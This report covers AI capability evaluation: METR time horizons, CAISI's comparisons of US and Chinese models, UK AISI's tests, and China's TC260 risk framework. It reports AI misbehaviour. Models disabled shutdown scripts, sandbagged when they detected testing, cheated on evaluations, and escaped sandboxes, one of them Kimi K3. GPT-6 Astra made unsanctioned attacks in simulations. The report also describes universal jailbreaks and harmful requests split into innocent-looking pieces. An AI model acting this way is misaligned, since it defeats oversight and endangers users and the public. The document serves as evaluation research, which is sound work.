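METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizons doubled around every seven months in the original data, which covers 2019 to 2025. In the latest update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving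 exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, compared with eight for doubling every four months.

If growth speeds up, a constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in what models can do. CAISI did not measure time horizons, but suppose Chinese models were eight months behind on METR's tasks too. They could manage tasks 45% as long as American models could if horizons double every seven months, but only 25% as long if horizons double every four months.

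Time horizons are less reliable for long tasks, because paying experts to spend days on a task is expensive. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. The upper bound on the time horizon of one recent model, Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate.

A long time horizon on checkable tasks does not carry over to work that needs judgement, either. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

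### Why an official might start from scores

Benchmark scores are comparable if the evaluator controls the test conditions. CAISI gives each model the same agent software, which lets it use tools over many steps, and the same limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On PortBench the limit is one million weighted tokens, with output counted in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. An agent with 400,000 tokens of output, one million of unique input and ten million of total input has therefore used 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. CAISI also reproduced the developers' own results on GPQA-Diamond to make sure that its setup had not handicapped the Chinese models.

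Scores from different evaluators are harder to compare. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. For example, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Another evaluator can repeat a public benchmark, although they may not get exactly the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. That difference is larger than the standard error would suggest, so something in the set-up may have changed. The difference did not affect the ranking, since Mythos Preview, the top model in CAISI's assessment, scored 57.2%.

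Speed is another advantage, perhaps the greatest one for a regulator. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing its weights, the parameters that anyone can download and run. Once the weights were public, no government could have recalled the model. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish the result, according to NIST (2026). An international panel takes many months to review the literature. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has called for even faster testing, with public assessments within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which carries the CNAS report in Chinese.

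Claims based on benchmark scores are also easier to refute. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. That claim was specific enough for CAISI to check on other tests and dispute. A statement that AI-assisted cyberattacks are a growing concern would be much harder to refute, because almost any evidence is compatible with it.

CAISI's conclusions have changed with its measurements, and it has published results that did not fit the story of American dominance. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that American AI "dominates". Seven months later CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found in 2025 that agents running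 on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that would derail them from their tasks. In July 2026 it found that none of the publicly available attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2.

### The dispute over the eight months

Much of the criticism of the DeepSeek V4 finding is about secrecy. CAISI uses private tests to guard against leaked questions, so DeepSeek and other outsiders can't check the tasks for errors or unfairness.

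The objection applies to only part of the evidence. DeepSeek V4 was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond (39 points), PortBench (34) and ARC-AGI-2 (33). CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond but describes it as public, and an independent foundation owns the ARC puzzles. Only PortBench is both CAISI's own and secret, and in May CAISI promised to describe it in depth later. The CTF-Archive-Diamond result has a different problem, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the challenges and used IRT to estimate the full score.

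A stronger criticism is that the choice of benchmarks decides the size of the lag. DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, beat it on FrontierScience and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Its combined score was nevertheless 199 points lower. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, the three with the widest gaps would carry half of the total weight, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the sole test in their domain. (The older benchmarks in the calculation will change this share somewhat.)

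CAISI answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to the suite in advance. That is a good answer, and DeepSeek is more open to the charge because it chose the tests in its own technical report. But a suite chosen in advance can still be a poor match for a particular user's needs. None of the nine benchmarks tests translation or customer service, for example, and a user who mainly wants help with mathematics would find no eight-month lag.

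The mathematics results also cast doubt on the assumption that each model has a single ability. DeepSeek V4 is rated 200 points below Opus 4.6, so it should score noticeably lower on OTIS-AIME-2025, but it scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. DeepSeek V4 may be unusually good at mathematics, or it may have been trained on similar questions. Either way, a single number leaves out something important about the model, and "about eight months behind" is best read as an average of lags that differ considerably by subject.

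Selection may also have affected the cost comparison. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price, and was left with only GPT-5.4 mini after excluding models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because the comparison method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

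Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, and so is measuring the cost of a solved task instead of the price of a token, since a model with cheap tokens may use more of them. The price filter is harder to defend because it removes the expensive American models that some customers would otherwise buy, so the comparison can't show how much those customers would save. DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on science questions, so the price of Opus 4.6 would be a relevant comparison for those questions. The CNAS report, which uses prices on online platforms, finds Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than similar American ones.

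Other measures appear to show a smaller or steadier gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI shows the gap widening while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The widening comes from the trend lines in CAISI's chart. In the text, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which is compatible with a constant lag.

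Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages do not contradict an eight-month lag, because they measure something else. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 points behind on PortBench.

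Percentages are even less informative for ratings such as Elo, because the zero point is arbitrary. DeepSeek V4's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would shrink to 20%, although no model's chance of solving any task would change. A lag in months avoids this problem and is easier to explain to a minister, but it depends on how fast the leader is improving. CNAS puts China's lag at 3 to 12 months, and a range like that probably describes the evidence more fairly than any single figure.

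The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. The centre, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, certainly has a national one, since its duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That is a reason to check its choices of benchmark and reference model carefully, but not to dismiss the scores, because most come from public tests that a sceptic could run on DeepSeek V4's downloadable weights.

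Political pressure could do more damage by stopping publication. In November 2026, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. According to the same story, the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

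The halt was not yet complete. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills from 17 September, about a month after the model's release. The analysis is by Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai. Since that assessment, NIST has listed new CAISI guidance, including a draft on uplift studies, but no assessment of a later model.

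## How safety institutes turn named risks into tests

Government safety institutes can combine risk taxonomies with benchmarks. They pick a few severe risks, write a threat model for each one, and test models on the steps where AI could make the most difference. A high score then suggests that a model could contribute to a particular harm, unlike a high score in competition mathematics. The method only works if the institute has picked the right risks and understood how each harm would happen.

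UK AISI is a useful example because it has published many of its results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, sums up tests on more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The tests cover six domains:

- hacking
- chemistry and biology
- autonomy, such as doing AI research without help
- loss of control, including a model's ability to copy itself to other computers
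- safeguards, the developers' defences against misuse
- effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence

Only some of these are harms. Safeguards are a defence, and autonomy is a skill that could contribute to several harms. The AI Security Institute learns about existing threats partly from the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, which probably helps explain why hacking and weapons feature so prominently.

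### From a harm to a score

Biological misuse is a good risk to follow through the process. UK AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, but its published results are enough to reconstruct the main steps:

| Step | Biological misuse |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone releases a dangerous virus |
| Actor | A person without scientific training |
| Bottleneck | Non-experts struggle to write or follow laboratory protocols |
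| Capability that removes it | Writing protocols to suit the reader, and giving advice when an experiment goes wrong |
| Task | Write a protocol; answer troubleshooting questions |
| Human baseline | People with PhDs; novices who have only the internet |
| Judgement | How much closer the model brings the novice to the harm |

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one takes an expert several hours, so this step could plausibly hold back a novice. UK AISI scores the protocols that models write on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. An AI judge assigns the scores, and UK AISI has checked some of them by testing the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

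Comparing models with experts measures the models' knowledge. On troubleshooting questions, experts score 44% and the best models score almost 90% higher, which works out at about 83%. These scores don't show whether a novice could use the advice, so UK AISI ran an uplift study in which non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (obtaining live virus in a laboratory) with either a frontier model or the internet alone. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

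This does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. UK AISI gives the ratio without the success rates behind it, and the same ratio fits very different results:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

A security official would probably worry most about a result like the one in the middle row, where most novices fail the task without AI but most complete it with AI.

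The judgement also has to cover the rest of the threat model, because someone with a feasible protocol still has to obtain the materials and do the work unnoticed. Trials with novices in real laboratories are a better guide to the laboratory work. In UK AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that the model helped, because determined people may both use the model more and work harder.

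A test built on a wrong guess about the bottleneck can fail to measure the risk. If novices fail mainly because they can't get the materials, models could become much better at writing protocols while the risk barely changed, and more precise scoring would not reveal the mistake.

### What each kind of test can show

Automated task sets take the fewest resources to run of any test. UK AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at every task, and software grades the answers. It sorts hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice (one to three years) to expert (at least ten years), so that readers can relate the scores to human skill.

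UK AISI also uses METR's method to measure models' hacking ability by how long tasks take human experts. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it used experts' recorded times for over a third of the tasks and other experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert that long. But only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can't measure the upper limit of that model's ability. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, even though this understates what they can do, because without the limit their success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

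Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine hacking skills. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. CAISI and UK AISI later used the same range to test Kimi K3.

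UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it network access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because the range was undefended. UK AISI was also cautious about the model's failure to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Test results can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

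Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview, notes that sceptics have questioned how much such results matter. They argue that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on various hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a range result as a forecast of attacks, but UK AISI did not do that. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more generally that capability tests need to be combined with operational factors and an analysis of impact. A threat model can supply both, but only if evaluators return to it after the test.

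Fraud needs a different kind of test, because criminals hide it and incident reports often don't state which model they used. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes tests based on three complex scenarios, which partly cover the scams that hacking challenges leave out. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes, while open-weight models with their safety training removed gave substantially more. Splitting a request into innocent-looking questions worked better than stating malicious intent openly or using a jailbreak (a technique for overriding a model's safeguards). A test using only openly criminal requests would therefore make models look safer than they are.

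In safeguard red teaming, UK AISI's experts measure how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request. They have found one in every system they have tested. The time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two systems released six months apart. This comparison covers only requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so safeguards in other areas may not have improved as much.

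The time also measures only how hard it is to make the model answer, and the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice. More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Studying how models affect users is the slowest method, but it can detect harms that do not appear in a model's output. Before the 2024 general election, 32% of British chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, used AI to research election topics. UK AISI then found in an experiment that chatbots and internet searches had almost the same effect on political knowledge, and that both increased belief in accurate information. Other researchers have found otherwise, and UK AISI treats the question as open. Its persuasion studies are less reassuring, because the techniques that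 made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### The results in December 2025 and since

UK AISI has published further work on all these domains in 2026, although it has not always repeated the same measurements:

| Domain | Position in December 2025 | Findings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 50% success on apprentice tasks; first expert task solved in 2025 | Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert tasks in April |
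| Chemistry and biology | Up to 60% above the PhD baseline on open-ended questions | Filtering the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard, but further training may undo it |
| Autonomy | Over 40% success on hour-long software tasks, up from under 5% in late 2023 | Agents' measured capability depends on how much computing power testers allow |
| Loss of control | About 60% success on self-replication tasks, up from 5% in 2023 | GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |
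| Safeguards | Universal jailbreaks for every system tested | An automated method generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems |
| Effects on society | 33% of UK adults surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | The phrasing of a question affects how readily a model flatters the user |

The hacking results have changed most. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The faster rate multiplies task length by nearly six in a year, compared with just under three for the slower one. Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though two models are too few to establish a new one. (The 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks is a little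 higher than the 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5, which could be chance or a change in the tests.)

It is easy to read too much into the self-replication figure, which covers only 11 simplified tasks. In 2025 the best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and stay there. UK AISI also searched over 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, and found no model that reasoned openly about doing it. This is somewhat reassuring about models' propensity to sandbag, but the search could have missed a model that concealed its reasoning.

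The 2026 work on loss of control is more worrying because it deals with what models do unprompted. The unsanctioned attacks in the GPT-6 Astra simulations were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. UK AISI also reported in July finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating makes a score harder to interpret because the model may have reached the answer without the skill the task is supposed to measure.

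Open-weight models remain a problem in every domain because their developers can't enforce safeguards. In July UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays as short as it is now, a government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model has perhaps half a year before that skill is available without safeguards.

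### The same test in different laboratories

Governments can trust each other's results only if their institutes get similar scores from similar tests. Since 2024 the institutes have worked on this through a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has its own counterpart body, is not a member.

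The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the network still had its new name and all ten members in July.

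The first joint exercise used deliberately easy material. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results (in per cent):

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
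|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes traced the original gap in mathematics to differences in token limits and in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Most of the gap disappeared after they shared their code and fixed these differences.

The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams chose to prompt the model differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Careful prompting gives a better idea of the best a model can do, though simple prompting may be closer to ordinary use. Prompting can have a large effect. The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, more than the 6 points that separated DeepSeek V4 from GPT-5.5 on CAISI's science test.

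*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore tested the safety of two open-weight models in ten languages and other institutes contributed their language skills. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) accepts that the methods were rigorous but calls the arrangement an "extractive collaboration". Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The criticism matters for reliability as well as fairness, because the nine institutes contributed to a single evaluation and did not each produce an independent result.

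The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in roughly 23% and 28% of cases about whether an agent had behaved safely. The AI judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. Automated grading makes large safety tests affordable, so this much disagreement is a serious problem.

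A model can also score higher on safety because it is less capable. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that handled sensitive information safely 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team examined the model's actions and found that it was worse in Farsi at using the tools it needed to follow the harmful instructions, with no sign of greater caution. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

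In the hacking part of the exercise, the choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting the testers varied. One of the two models did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed, so a setting that suits one model can disadvantage another. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores may therefore understate what these two models could do, although better models might have worked around such faults.

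Some of the lessons have quickly become outdated. In 2025, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was still making progress on UK AISI's ranges at 100 million tokens, so an institute that had kept to the old limit would have badly underestimated the model.

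The network has turned part of this experience into its first written guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), which tells evaluators to define why they are testing and what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It requires the same scoring rules for every model, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do. Following this guidance would have made the reason for the difference between the American and British reading scores clear in advance, though it would not have made the scores equal.

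The guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of capability, which are the easiest part of evaluation. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, and propensity and uplift studies, which UK AISI relies on for many of its most important findings. The institute wrote in February that the network's members agreed on the need to test whole AI systems as well as models, but that there was no scientific consensus yet on how to do it. The members plan to concentrate on agents next.

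### A list of risks that has run ahead of the tests

Agents that deal with other agents raise risks that institutes can describe but can't yet test well. In August 2026 the Australian department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute published a framework for them by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The researchers, from Gradient Institute, sort risks by who governs the agents:

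| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | A company's internal system for processing claims |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | A marketplace where different companies' agents trade |
| Open environments | No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the open internet |

The list includes agents that coordinate through hidden messages, agents that act too fast for people to intervene, and groups of agents that acquire abilities none of them has alone. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act. A company can redesign its own claims system, but it can't rewrite another company's agent, and on the open internet there may be nobody who can fix a problem.

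Such risks don't fit well into the steps that work for biology. The threat model may have no malicious actor, and the dangerous capability may not belong to any single model. Two companies' purchasing agents could each pass every individual test and still settle on prices that neither company would have approved. An evaluator would have to test the agents together to detect this, and might need both companies to cooperate.

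Reid and colleagues name multi-agent evaluation as a gap. They present a selection of risks weighted by current evidence, not a complete catalogue, and without tests nobody can be sure it includes the risks that will matter most. But the framework is already of some use to a company considering connecting its agents to a marketplace, because the company can find out who controls the other agents without waiting for a benchmark.

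### Narrow remits, private results and voluntary access

Choosing a short list means leaving risks out. When the UK institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it dropped its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, criticised the change (UKTN, 2025). UK AISI also says it studies social effects closely tied to AI capabilities rather than more diffuse economic or environmental ones. It has run a pilot study on productivity at work, but a minister who wants to know about jobs would learn little from its six domains. The narrow focus is defensible for a technical institute as long as another public body covers the rest.

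Outsiders can check only part of what the institutes find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models or companies behind its results, so a customer can't tell which system took 10 minutes to jailbreak and which took seven hours. UK AISI has a good reason to keep details of its biological tasks private, because publishing them could help someone cause harm. The case for hiding product names is weaker, and the 2026 hacking evaluations do name them. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous material, which seems sensible.

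Institutes also depend on what developers let them see. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. Developers give it access to some models before release, sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version. The UK government says developers get findings in return that they can use to strengthen their defences. UK AISI often can't retrain models to bring out hidden abilities, and it does not always use as much computing power as a determined attacker might. It acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate what models can do.

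Test environments have had security failures, and UK AISI reported in October 2026 that it still had work to do on securing its evaluations. Developers therefore have a reasonable basis for being cautious about sharing their most capable models. This also makes voluntary access more fragile, because a developer that wants to avoid an awkward result can cite the same security concerns.

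## The Chinese government's risk classification

UK AISI picks a few severe risks and builds tests for them. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers many more risks, from badly labelled training data to AI escaping human control, and sets out countermeasures for each category, with testing as only one of them. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The latest, version 3.0, gives much more space to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and describes models that mislead the people testing them.

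### Who writes the framework and what force it has

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening ceremony of China's national cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 brought in research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. The CAC therefore has a good deal of influence over the document, although TC260 issues it.

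Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it "not mandatory" but a benchmark for regulators. In the Chinese text of the same interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler for measuring companies. A developer that ignored it might still have to explain itself to the regulator. Wen also expects companies that follow it to win users' trust, which is plausible but hard to verify.

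More specific documents have followed. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on agents.

China has no general AI law. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, describes the country's strategy as adding AI provisions to existing legislation. This approach may be changing. A senior Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For now, regulators and companies share the framework as an official list of AI risks, but nobody can enforce it in court.

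### What each revision added

TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework has since grown like this:

| Version | Released | Branches of risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
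| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent; application | First official list; a future loss-of-control scenario |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent; application; secondary | Five grades of risk; principles for trustworthy AI; a principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Inherent; application; secondary | Separate entries for agents and for embodied AI; a risk management framework for agents |

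Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from the way people use it, and secondary risks from its effects on society. (TC260's English text calls the last group both "secondary" and "derivative".)

The secondary branch was new in version 2.0, but many of its concerns had already appeared in version 1.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists job losses, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control among these earlier concerns. TC260 gave them their own branch in 2025 and expanded some of them. For example, version 1.0 mentioned jobs only briefly and ambiguously, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), while version 2.0 predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

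Changes in the technology explain much of the revision. Geopolitechs cites the arrival of agents and of small open-source models that made powerful AI easier to obtain. Wen gives a similar reason for version 3.0: since late 2025, large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now have physical effects.

The wording on loss of control shows the same shift. In 2024 TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. It calls for vigilance about whether progress will outrun people's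 ability to predict and control it.

### Inherent risks

Version 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks under four headings:

| Source | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | Invented output; unreliable safety mechanisms; malicious instructions hidden in input; unexpected behaviour |
| Algorithms | 3 | Reasoning that nobody can explain; bias; errors in unfamiliar conditions |
| Data | 7 | Unclear origins; poor labelling; poisoning; flawed synthetic data |
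| Computing infrastructure and operating environment | 3 | Faulty chips; insecure components; foreign cut-offs of supplies |

Data has the most entries, which is perhaps natural for a cybersecurity committee. Some concern the law as much as safety, such as training on data with no record of its legal origin. Others are technical, such as repeatedly training models on unfiltered AI-generated text, which makes rare information disappear and errors build up.

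In the entry on safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model alone designs its safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. If the model is open, users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy already in use. Chinese companies have released many of the leading open models, so this second criticism applies to China's own products.

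The fourth entry on models is the most relevant to benchmark-led evaluation. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security controls. It may even "actively deceive evaluators, conceal its true capabilities, [or] refuse user instructions" (translated).

TC260 supports this with three kinds of incident from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real outside systems. This description fits the Hugging Face breach, though TC260 does not name it.

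The incidents are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because TC260 names no models and gives no rates. They also don't show whether Chinese models behave this way, but at least one has done something similar. Reuters reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a UK AISI testing sandbox in August 2026.

### Application risks

The application branch begins with agents, and TC260 divides their risks by the part of the agent that fails. A company's purchasing agent could run into all four:

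| Risk | What might happen to a purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals its login and pays a fake supplier |
| Reasoning and planning | It takes "cut costs" to mean cancelling the company's insurance |
| Use of tools | A doctored price-comparison plug-in feeds it false quotes |
| Memory | An attacker plants false bank details, which it uses for months |

These are mostly familiar security problems. A human buyer can also lose a password or trust a false invoice, but an agent may repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

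Embodied AI (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act physically) also has four entries. A machine can misjudge its surroundings, for instance after a sudden change of light. It can injure someone or damage a production line. It can make people emotionally dependent on it, particularly if it provides care or companionship. A fault in one machine can also spread to the rest when many work together, as in an automated warehouse.

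Cyberattack comes next, with three entries. The first is that AI lets people with little skill launch attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The second is that it makes defences built on fixed rules less effective. The third is that an agent with a legitimate goal may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack without human involvement, in serious cases causing widespread incidents without warning. TC260 links this last danger to giving agents permissions, such as network access and the right to run programs, without strong enough isolation and monitoring.

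Some application risks already in version 1.0 are closer to ordinary misuse. Geopolitechs mentions deepfakes used in scams, failures of critical infrastructure, and help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

### Secondary risks

Secondary risks are the effects of AI on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms. TC260 also puts AI's escape from human control in this category. The placement is slightly odd, because losing control of AI is a different sort of problem from rising electricity use and would need much faster action.

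A single event can belong to all three branches. The Hugging Face breach was unexpected model behaviour (inherent), an autonomous cyberattack (application) and a small case of lost control (secondary). Each branch has a different remedy: the developer can retrain the model, the company running the agent can restrict its permissions, and a government can prepare an emergency response.

### Grading a risk

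A list that puts poor labelling beside the loss of human control needs some way of separating them. Version 1.0 included only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 introduced grades for the risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and bases them on three dimensions:

- the setting in which people use the AI
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of its use

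The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three dimensions and has an appendix on grading.

Suppose a clinic introduces AI in stages. The grades here are illustrative judgements, not TC260's, but they show what each dimension contributes:

| System | Setting | Level of intelligence | Scale | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives opening hours | Reception | Answers simple questions | One clinic | Low |
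| Chatbot that tells patients whether to see a doctor | Medical | Answers simple questions | One clinic | Moderate |
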